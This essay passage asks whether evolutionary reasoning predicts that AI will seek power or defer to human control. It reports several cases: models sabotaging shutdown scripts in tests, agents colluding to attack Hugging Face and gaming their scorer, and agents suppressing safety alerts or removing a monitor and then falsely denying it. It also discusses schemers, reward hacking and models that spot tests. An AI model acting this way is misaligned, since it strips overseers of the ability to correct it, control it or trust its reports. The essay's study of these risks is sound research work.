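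Bostrom's remedy was coordination. He argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes, for instance by taxing the reinvestors to support the musicians. In the first step of his argument, Sutton denies that we have such an agency. Both think that without central coordination, competition will decide who inherits the future, but they disagree about whether this is bad. Sutton told an audience in Shanghai that humans and AI can both flourish through "decentralized cooperation", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Bostrom worries that decentralised competitors keep cooperating only while it benefits them. But a singleton has its own dangers, because whoever controls it controls everyone, and this gives Sutton's preference some force.

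Evolution has no goal, so it supports neither a special status for humans nor a mandate for machines to succeed them. Deference to humans is as vulnerable to selection as music is in Bostrom's story. Whether it spreads or declines depends on copying rates, regardless of how highly humans rank themselves or whether someone believes that the universe has moved on to machines.

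## The view that a mind which never evolved has no urge to dominate

Evolution gave animals goals, and many animals fight for rank, territory or mates. Some scientists find this reassuring about AI. They reason that if natural selection gave animals the urge to dominate, a machine it never shaped should lack that urge, however clever it becomes.

### The case from biology

Zador and LeCun made the best-known version of this argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with ambition because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave offspring. They argue that intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal. It can help an animal survive, as horns or sharp claws can, but it doesn't create a wish to rule. The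 goals come from instincts, which natural selection built into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems didn't go through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Other clever animals seem to support this. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over females. Males and females of the same species presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain why the males fight. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They suspect that if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans, fewer people would expect a clever machine to want power.

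In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things have goals because they have to keep rebuilding themselves from food and other resources, and die if they stop. Natural selection therefore gave them mechanisms that steer them towards whatever keeps them alive. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. An AI model doesn't maintain itself in this way. If the power fails, the model stops until data centre staff restart it. Its goals come from its users, and the market rewards it for being useful to them. Heylighen concludes that nothing in the making of today's AI would give it a desire to control people or eliminate rivals.

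In *What Does AI Want?*, published in July 2026, Boudry blames much of the fear of AI domination on two meanings of the word "goal". It can refer to the drives of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next and belong to a self that wants to go on existing, or to the targets of digital systems, which are narrow, tied to a context, and have no self behind them. He argues that people who fear AI domination start out describing a system with a target and end up describing one with drives. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

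### Testing the premises

The shared argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The urge to dominate comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.
2. AI systems did not go through blind selection.
3. Therefore AI systems have no urge to dominate.

The conclusion follows only if natural selection is the only source of the urge. Elephants and orangutans are good evidence for Zador and LeCun's main point, that intelligence isn't enough to produce a drive for dominance. But female elephants evolved by natural selection too, so natural selection isn't enough either. It produces the drive where dominance helps animals leave offspring. Comparing animals can't show whether some other process could produce the same behaviour, because all animals evolved.

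The premise that AI did not evolve is mostly true, since people decide which models to build, sell and retire. But training is partly like evolution. Heylighen himself compares reinforcement learning to evolution's trial and error. People choose the scoring rule, but nobody inspects what each adjustment does to the model, so a habit that raises the score can take hold even if nobody wanted it.

Persistence might help a model solve mathematics problems, though wanting to rule the world usually wouldn't. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access to it. Mowshowitz thinks that training the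 model not to give up also taught it to keep going when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Boudry's distinction between drives and targets doesn't fit this model very well. Its goal came from people, and it had no evident concern for itself, but it pursued that goal for a long time and past the limits that people had set. Heylighen's account of human goals also weakens the distinction. He points out that people eat without restraint when hungry and remember their diet when they aren't, and are selfish in some situations and generous in others. If so, human goals depend on context too, and the main difference left is that drives belong to a self with a stake in its own survival. That may not be the difference that matters most for control.

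### Self-preservation as a means to an end

A system could also try to stay switched on because it has worked out that it can't finish its task if it is switched off. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

Russell put the argument to LeCun in a public exchange after the 2019 article. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose that the reward is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and that there is a 5% chance of someone switching the robot off on the way. The robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves its off-switch alone, and 0.99 if it can disable the switch first with a 1% risk of breaking itself. A robot that always picks the option with the higher expected reward will disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death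 and no evolutionary history. It would do the same if its job were to fetch tea or sort the post.

LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived, and that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to leave safeguards out of its objective. The arithmetic partly supports him. If the designer subtracts 0.1 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth only 0.89 and the robot leaves it alone. The robot also leaves the switch alone if disabling it carries a 10% risk of breakage, or if it never considers doing so. Whether the robot resists shutdown therefore depends on what its goal includes, how risky resistance is, and which options it considers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly finds that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting down advanced AI would be catastrophically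 difficult.

LeCun's safeguard is harder to write than the coffee example suggests. A penalty for touching the off switch wouldn't stop the robot from locking the kitchen door or talking the person out of pressing the switch. LeCun also argues that the robot has no reason to resist being switched off once the coffee has arrived, but that is less reassuring when the task takes weeks.

#### Heylighen's reply from the frame problem

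Bostrom illustrated the danger with an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The example relies on his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Heylighen's more fundamental objection is that no real mind could work like that, because it is impossible to examine everything that might be relevant to a decision, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

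Even in chess, a simple case, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns produce roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Removing every obstacle to paperclip production would be harder still, since the obstacles include hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites leads to more rust.

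Living things cope because they have many values, which direct their attention to what is relevant and rule out most options before they consider them. Heylighen argues that language models picked up similar filters from human writing, along with knowledge. A model continues a text in ways people would find plausible, so if someone asks it to design a very efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest human bodies as raw material.

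Heylighen disagrees here with his allies Zador and LeCun, who say that intelligence supplies only the means and can serve whatever goals people set. Their view is very close to the orthogonality thesis. It reassures them because people will choose the goals, but it alarms Bostrom because people may choose badly. Heylighen is reassured because he thinks instead that intelligence and human values go together in these models.

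He is right that no machine can calculate the best possible plan for an open world, but machines could still converge on the same subgoals. Chess programs can't search the whole game either, yet they have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. They also protect their queens, because a queen is useful in nearly any position. Staying in operation and gaining resources are useful in the same general way. An AI agent can notice the obstacle in front of it without listing every possible one, just as a person can see that savings will help without foreseeing every expense. If anything, a system that can't calculate everything has more use for such rules of thumb.

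The idea of learned filters is more promising, and may well explain why ordinary chatbots don't propose monstrous plans. But a plausible step can still be unethical, and human writing is full of people who cheat and cut corners. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI trying to help a user keep a job, which might look for incriminating material about the user's boss to use as blackmail. He expects developers to prevent such things with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse unethical steps. Perhaps they will, but in his example instrumental reasoning harms someone without any selfishness in the machine, so the frame problem hasn't ruled out such harm.

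### Motives borrowed from human writing

An AI trained on human text could acquire evolved drives from it as well as values, because the text describes many people who fear death and want power, and many fictional machines that do too. Zador and LeCun complain that stories about HAL and Skynet mislead the public, but developers also train language models on such stories. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments is most likely a statistical pattern learned from text written by beings with a survival instinct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, so that discussion of misbehaving AI helps to cause the misbehaviour.

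Boudry replies that such an AI only appears to have a motive. In biology, a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is fooling anyone, but its genes spread when the trick works. A language model in use gains nothing comparable, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools the user. So he thinks a "deceptive" model isn't really a deceiver, just as a chatbot that professes undying love isn't really in love. He does accept that the appearance of a motive can be worrying enough.

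Whether the difference matters for control depends on what the system can do. A declaration of love is only words, but an agent with access to a company's files may really delete them while imitating a disloyal employee. Boudry quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which defends talk of AI drives as "useful and predictive". That seems the right test for someone trying to keep control of a system. If treating the system as though it wanted to stay on predicts what it will do, its overseers should plan for that behavior.

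Still, Boudry's distinction matters in practice, because an imitated motive might vanish when the context changes, which would make a patient, secret plan less likely. It might also be easier to remove. *Existential Indifference* argues that if self-preservation is a learned pattern, developers can train it away with the kind of fine-tuning they already use. That may not go smoothly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models are now very old and were answering questionnaires, but they had received the kind of training that developers use to make models behave well.

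#### What the shutdown tests can tell

Experiments on shutdown haven't cleanly separated these explanations. In May 2025, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Palisade Research gave several models easy mathematics problems, warned them that the machine might shut down before they finished, and asked them to allow it. In 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, o3 did so 7 times and o4-mini once. The models from Google, xAI and Anthropic complied in that test. Palisade suspected that training on mathematics and coding had rewarded the OpenAI models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

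*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* reports a more mundane explanation from Rajamanoharan and Nanda. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and may simply have resolved the conflict the wrong way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* describes a test in which a small model chooses between continuing and stopping. It similarly cautions that a choice to continue looks like self-preservation but doesn't prove that the model has any such aim.

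*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that resistance to shutdown in Palisade's tests differed considerably between developers, with xAI's Grok 4 resisting most, and infers that the behaviour depends on particular training choices. That is some evidence for Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a survival instinct with it. It also means that a model can resist shutdown without having evolved.

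### Agents that did not wait

Kaplan's description of an AI waiting for input fits a chatbot, which computes nothing between messages. An agent, however, can work for days on a single instruction, because a program feeds the result of each step back to the model as new input. Somebody still has to start the agent, but that doesn't determine what it does afterwards.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone on an assigned target. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents'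 messages and written reasoning for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

The investigators had AI tools classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Ninety-seven agents wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score them, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. For about 60 of the 100, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scoring. The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers honestly, and they put much of their effort into beating this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

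None of this looks like an attempt to rule anyone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained high-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, and that OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to complete the tests. Some agents gave up their own runs in risky experiments that would help the others, which an animal with a strong survival instinct would be unlikely to do. Judging by these agents, Zador and LeCun were right that a capable AI need not have such an instinct.

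The agents' behaviour fits instrumental reasoning much better. They sought access and information because these might help with the score. Several of those that gave up their runs had concluded that their chances were already poor, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps near zero, which made sacrifice rational. Imitation may also have contributed, since the agents wrote about teamwork, fairness and keeping promises in very human terms. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't establish how much each contributed.

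The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined particular steps on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part. A search of some 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents sometimes asked other agents for permission to take a doubtful step. Another, under pressure to sacrifice its run, wrote, "We should obey collective." So the agents could accept instructions that went against their own interests, but they took those instructions from other machines rather than from humans.

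OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative". The incident occurred in a hacking test, which arguably invites hacking, but the cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 came from routine programming. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, one agent was told not to send messages in a workplace chat app, took this to include safety alerts, and suppressed them. A few days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly said that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

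CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI was still trying to work out whether the agents did this because they were overzealous in following instructions or because they tended to evade monitoring. The company has suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The answer matters a great deal for predicting what such agents will do next. But even if the innocent explanation is right, the security team lost its alerts, and an agent gave a person false information about a safeguard.

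### No urge to dominate, and no deference either

Zador and LeCun end their article by saying that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". Their argument doesn't support this conclusion, because they give reasons to think that a machine won't want to command people but only assume that people will be able to command it.

Knowing that a system has no urge to dominate doesn't tell anyone whether it will accept correction. Proponents of this view cite animals such as the orangutan, which has no wish to rule over humans, but a wild orangutan won't come down from a tree because someone tells it to. An AI running a waterworks could likewise have no ambition and still keep the pumps on against the engineers' orders, perhaps because it cares only about the patients in a hospital that uses the water. Deference can also exist alongside ambition. An army officer may want very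 badly to become a general and still obey every order, including an order to retire.

If intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, people could use a machine with no ambition of its own for conquest. Zador and LeCun accept this and expect people to turn AI into weapons. Heylighen and Boudry make an exception for agents that people allow to copy themselves freely, which they think could evolve selfish goals. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents.

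The lack of a survival instinct makes deference easier in one respect, because an AI developer may not have to overcome fear as a horse trainer does. Shutdown might only prevent the system from finishing its task. How much that matters to the system depends on what training has taught it to value, and an agent that values its score above the limits of its assignment already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

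## The view that selection does not pass on its own aim

Developers can't directly decide what a system will want, only what to reward in training. Many AI safety researchers expect the two to differ and cite human evolution as the precedent. Selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced humans who want food, sex and status, and who invented contraception so they could have sex without reproducing.

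### Sex, contraception and proxies

For most of human history, sex often led to pregnancy, so genes that gave people a strong desire for sex tended to spread, although nobody knew what a gene was. Sex was a proxy for fitness, something a creature pursues because it went together with reproductive success in the past. With reliable contraception, a couple can now have sex twice a week for 30 years, about 3,000 times, and have two children or none. Their desire may be as strong as their ancestors' was, but it does much less for their fitness.

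John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, described living things as adaptation executors rather than fitness maximisers. A fitness maximiser would work out how to leave the most descendants in each new situation, and do that. An adaptation executor acts on desires and habits that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they still help.

People fit the second description much better. In *A lot of people want kids*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observe that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people wanted above all to spread their genes, donors would pay the banks.

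Selection hasn't stopped, though. In a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Shoshannah Tekofsky argues that contraception has created a new selection pressure. People who want children for their own sake now leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so in time most people will descend from them. That seems plausible if the environment stays stable for long enough. Thomas Kwa replies that an AI may not face any such further selection. A failed proxy for deference could also be harder to repair than a failed proxy for fitness, because a system that has stopped deferring may resist retraining.

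### From genes to training scores

Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this reasoning to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They distinguished the objective used to score a system during training from any objective the trained system pursues. Gradient descent keeps parameters that score well, so it can produce a system with a different goal if pursuing that goal also scored well in training. They also described a more worrying possibility, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well to avoid having its goal changed.

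A small experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows the simpler kind of failure. Researchers rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always put in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right, because heading for the corner had earned the same reward in training as heading for the cheese.

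Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic and think developers will almost certainly fail to give AI the drives they intend. Their main example, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is the human taste for sugar. Early humans who liked sweet things got more energy from their food, so selection left people with a sweet tooth. People now make sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Developers similarly can't put a desire to help people directly into a model, so they reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as human approval. A powerful AI that wanted those signs might drug people to make them express happiness, or it might want something stranger, as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. The sucralose example shows that developers could fail in this way, but an example from one species is not enough to show that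 they almost certainly will.

Suppose that developers try to teach deference by rewarding a model whenever it accepts an order to stop. In training, stopping will coincide with a high score and a pleased overseer, and usually also with an overseer who is right and a task too trivial to argue over. The model could come to want any of these. If it wants pleased overseers, it may learn to flatter them. If it wants whatever a well-informed overseer would want, it will stop in every exercise where the overseer is right, but keep the waterworks running when it knows that the engineers are wrong. That model would be benevolent, but its developers might not notice that it lacked deference until they needed it to stop.

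### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human case has almost no bearing on AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he describes evolution as working on two levels. It shaped the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, but each brain then learns on its own. At roughly two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one small change to the species per generation. Evolution also doesn't intervene when somebody learns a habit that is bad for their fitness. By contrast, gradient descent adjusts an AI's network directly, and developers can change the rewards when they dislike what they see.

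Pope also denies that contraception is a case of training in one environment and use in another. Modern people learn their desires in the modern world, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs of the same design. The worry about AI, by contrast, concerns a single system that behaves differently once its circumstances change.

This is a good point, but the history of contraception partly answers it. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They kept learning as adults, but they hardly needed new desires to see its advantages. They wanted much the same things as before, and had fewer children once they had the pill.

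In the discussion under So8res's post, Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them want it. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport by altering only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still in training. It will presumably also have a concept of deference, since any current language model can define the word. Training could therefore attach a desire to the right concept, which evolution could not do. It still might not, because a model can understand deference without caring about it, just as biologists who understand fitness still use contraception.

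James Payor replies to Pope that gradient descent doesn't act on a separate store of values either. It makes whichever small changes improve the score and, like evolution, doesn't select for how the improvement comes about. Both writers seem right, because gradient descent acts more directly on the mind it shapes than evolution did, but developers still grade the model's outputs.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that the analogy matches evolution with the wrong part of AI development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can.) Evolution had to discover the brain's learning algorithm from scratch, whereas people write the learning algorithms for AI. Byrnes therefore compares evolution to the engineers, the human genome to their code, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's thoughts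 and actions to the trained system's.

Byrnes wrote this when GPT-3 was a leading model, and he expected AGI to need a different kind of system that keeps learning as it works. Language models have since become much more capable using networks that gradient descent produced and nobody fully understands, which makes the evolution analogy look somewhat better than he thought. Buckman defends the analogy outright in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. His mathematical arguments are close to Frank's, but they concern how change happens rather than which desires result.

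The problem remains at Byrnes's level. He expects giving an AI the intended goals to be very difficult however people build it, and human childhood suggests why. A girl whose parents praise her for telling the truth may grow up to love the truth, to love praise, or to be truthful only when someone could check.

Pope draws a stronger conclusion than Byrnes. He says that if we understand why evolution turned out as it did, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution even as an illustration. He imagines a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps, and argues that other car makers have nothing to learn from it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere.

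Evolution refutes the general rule that a mind will want whatever it was selected for. But it doesn't show how often, or how badly, AI training will break that rule. The details of training are far more useful for predicting that than the evolutionary history of apes.

### Fitness as a measure

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputes the premise that evolution had a single aim to pass on. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets every pale moth breed but only half of the dark ones. If they are otherwise equally fertile, pale moths have twice the fitness of dark ones. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks selection in the wild also acts on particular traits, and a change in the environment can reverse which colour does better.

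Biological theory gives this view some support. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each of them fitness can measure the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

If selection favoured particular traits, people have largely kept them. They still want sex, and most still want children and look after them. Sotala adds that people have always weighed having children against other things. Foragers have fewer children than farmers, because foragers must carry small children from camp to camp while farmers can put theirs to work. Some foraging societies have also limited their families by infanticide. On his account, contraception is a new way for people to limit family size, which they have long done. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people had no children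 and wanted none.

Sotala accepts that a trained goal may have different results once circumstances change, but he rejects the stronger claim that, by default, an AI will end up with behaviour its makers wouldn't recognise. If anything, he sees weak evidence for optimism, because trainers can hold their selection criterion fixed, while the criterion in natural selection keeps changing. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* similarly argues that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get systems that perform them.

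*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that humans are a great success by evolution's standard, since intelligence enormously increased their numbers instead of driving them extinct. A comment under *Have we really forsaken natural selection* rightly responds that this success supports the prediction that AI will be good at surviving, but not that it will do what people trained it to do.

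In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about children with a thought experiment about a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child would keep the same personality, never fall ill and live much longer. They expect most parents would eventually want it. If so, parents care about their children and not about their genes, and technology could one day separate the two completely.

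Sotala could agree, because he never said that parents care about genes. The two sides disagree about whether what developers want from AI is more like children or more like genes, but they hardly disagree about human beings. Parents see their children every day, and selection could act on how much parents cared for them. Genes were invisible, and nobody could want to spread them before knowing that they existed.

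Deference is partly like the case of children, because a training exercise can include an order to stop, and the developer can see whether the model stops and reward it. But deference means accepting the order even when able to resist, and developers can't safely test that by giving a very capable model a real chance to overpower them. They can simulate such a chance, but the model may recognise the simulation. So developers can directly reward obedience under supervision, but have to hope that this also leads the model to obey when it could resist.

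### Three motives, one behaviour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, a way of predicting an AI's motives from the process that selected them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, explains the model in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are roughly whatever inside an AI drives its choices. Patterns that produce behaviour that training reinforces survive and influence what the AI does after release. To predict an AI's motives, one therefore asks which patterns would do most to cause their own selection.

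The follow-up lists three prominent answers:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to have influence after release, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, and want influence after release because it will give them the power to achieve it.
- **Kludges** pursue a bundle of proxies that fitted the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

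All three motivations produce the same behavior in training, because each leads an AI to do whatever training rewards most. A desire to defer is not among them, and it can compete with them only as long as deferring earns the most reward.

Suppose a developer trains a model to run a waterworks and regularly orders it to stop. Of three candidate models, one wants to defer, one wants reward, and one wants to keep the water flowing at any cost but expects the developer to retrain it if it disobeys now. Each candidate gets a point for stopping, so all three stop.

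These candidates all score the same, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. If 60% of them wanted to defer at the start, 60% will still want to after a million exercises, apart from chance and copying errors. A single training run has no population, but the result is similar, because changing the network's motive wouldn't change its score and so training on that score wouldn't favor one motive over another.

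The motives separate only when circumstances change:

| What the model wants | Correct scoring rewards stopping | Faulty scoring rewards only finished work | Nobody can enforce the order or score the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| To defer | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Reward | Stops | Carries on | Has no reason to stop |
| Flowing water, and complies for now | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |

The right-hand column matters most for control over very capable AI, and ordinary training contains little or nothing like it.

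Human motives show how much the difference can matter. The follow-up points out that curiosity, a taste for risk and the desire for status all helped some people in the ancestral environment. Today these motives lead to quite different lives. Curious people are more likely to become researchers, and risk-takers are more likely to become entrepreneurs or criminals.

Bad behaviour doesn't identify a motive much better than good behaviour does. AI systems often "reward hack", meaning that they get a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. If a coherent desire for reward causes this, a more capable version might seize control of its own scoring, given the chance. A system that has only learned a few simple tricks is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar plan competently. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents showed great interest in their written reasoning in how the test would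 score them. That looks like a desire for reward, but habits from heavily scored training could produce similar reasoning.

### What decides between the motives

A few scoring mistakes can outweigh many correct scores. In the waterworks example, suppose that in 5 of every 100 exercises the scoring program counts only finished work and gives no points to a model that stops. The deferring candidate then earns 95 points while the others earn 100. If the three start in equal numbers and leave copies in proportion to their scores, the deferring share falls from 33% to 15% after 20 rounds and to 4% after 50. The 95 correctly scored exercises don't prevent this, because all three candidates score the same on them.

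Developers can use the same arithmetic in their favour by adding exercises in which the scoring seems to be off but isn't. A model that stops only to earn reward would carry on and lose points. This works until the model suspects that any apparent lapse in supervision may be a test. After that, selection favours both models that defer and models that are good at spotting tests.

*From personas to intentions* warns that a model may pass safety evaluations and keep its unwanted drives if training improves its results without changing its underlying motives. The post calls for evidence that can distinguish between competing explanations of the same behaviour, which more examples of good behaviour in familiar situations won't provide.

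The motives a model starts with also matter, because when motives score equally, the one that was there first has an advantage. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards it for stopping. That writing describes loyal servants and honest officials as well as schemers, so developers can have some influence over a model's motives by choosing its training text, beyond the influence they have through the score.

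Some motives may also be easier for training to produce than others. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution was better suited than gradient descent to producing real friendliness. Evolution had to specify the human brain with about 3 billion letters of DNA, or 750 megabytes, which is too little to hold a complete guide to lying, so it strongly favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way to build a creature that looks like a good friend is to build one that is. Gradient descent sets billions of parameters directly and can store a huge number of patterns for appearing friendly, so it has less need to make an AI actually friendly.

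This interesting argument comes from people who otherwise rely on the comparison with evolution. But it's a guess about which solutions gradient descent reaches most easily, and they accept that gradient descent keeps some bias towards simplicity. The argument also weakens the case for some of their own fears, because a network with room for a vast number of separate habits might become a kludge, with no long-term goal to scheme for.

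Motives can also change after selection has shaped them. The follow-up to the behavioral selection model says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. A system that thinks about what it wants could decide that its habit of deferring was only a product of training and drop it, or decide that deferring is wise and hold to it more firmly. The follow-up also predicts that culture will shape AI motives, as it has shaped human ones, once AI systems have better memory and can communicate more effectively with each other. Developers who had managed to verify an AI's motives at release would then have to keep checking them.

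An unintended motive need not be dangerous if it is easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such motives to hunger, which selection gave to humans and which most people can now satisfy without harming anyone. A motive becomes dangerous when an AI can best satisfy it by evading its developers' control. If a model wants reward, developers could give it plenty, so that it has little to gain from cheating. That might make the model much safer, but it would be cooperating because its developers rewarded it well, and someone else could offer it more.

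## The view that AI is being bred to defer

Several writers think AI developers are like dog breeders, who can see how each dog behaves and decide which ones have puppies. In their view, comparisons with human evolution leave out the most important fact about AI, which is that people choose what gets copied.

Boudry and Friederich developed this argument in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and most dogs are friendly. They think Hendrycks changes what he means by "natural selection". He shows that AI undergoes it in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but then expects the selfishness that tends to come from blind selection.

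### How Darwinian AI development is

A process that meets Lewontin's conditions can be more or less Darwinian. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a space with several dimensions, with wild animals in one corner as the clearest cases. Most computer viruses are further from that corner because they don't mutate, although some spread faster than others. Empires are marginal too, since they grow at each other's expense but don't have offspring. Four of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss matter most for AI.

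The first dimension is how faithfully copies match the original. Evolution needs copying that is very accurate but not perfect, since perfect copies would never differ. After proofreading and repair, cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one error per 10 billion DNA letters copied. Boudry and Friederich leave open where AI falls on this dimension, because Hendrycks doesn't explain whether new variants would come from copying errors or from designers. The answer also depends on what counts as a copy, since a duplicate of a model's parameters is normally exact, while a successor model resembles its predecessor much more loosely.

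Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, which biologists call vertical inheritance. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, which is called horizontal inheritance. AI has a lot of horizontal inheritance because companies borrow from one another. This borrowing could spread good techniques for teaching deference as well as techniques that undermine it.

Evolution in the wild also happens mostly through small genetic changes, though occasionally a whole chromosome is duplicated. AI engineers can replace an entire design at once.

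Among the dimensions of evolution, Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to direction by intelligent agents. People direct AI development both when they choose which variants to try and when they choose which to keep. The second choice has more influence. Even if every variant were random, a breeder who always kept the gentlest animals would end up with gentle ones.

AI development also differs from evolution in the wild on the other three dimensions, but those differences don't show that it will produce docile systems. If people copied ruthless systems more than gentle ones, exact copying and large steps would make ruthlessness spread sooner. The case for expecting docile AI therefore depends entirely on who chooses which systems to copy and what they choose.

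### Developers, customers and regulators as breeders

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets this definition, they argue, because people decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. Developers, customers and regulators all do some of the choosing, and none of them wants a system that turns on its users. In a blog post that makes the argument more plainly, Boudry points out that when a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its maker rushes to stamp out the behaviour.

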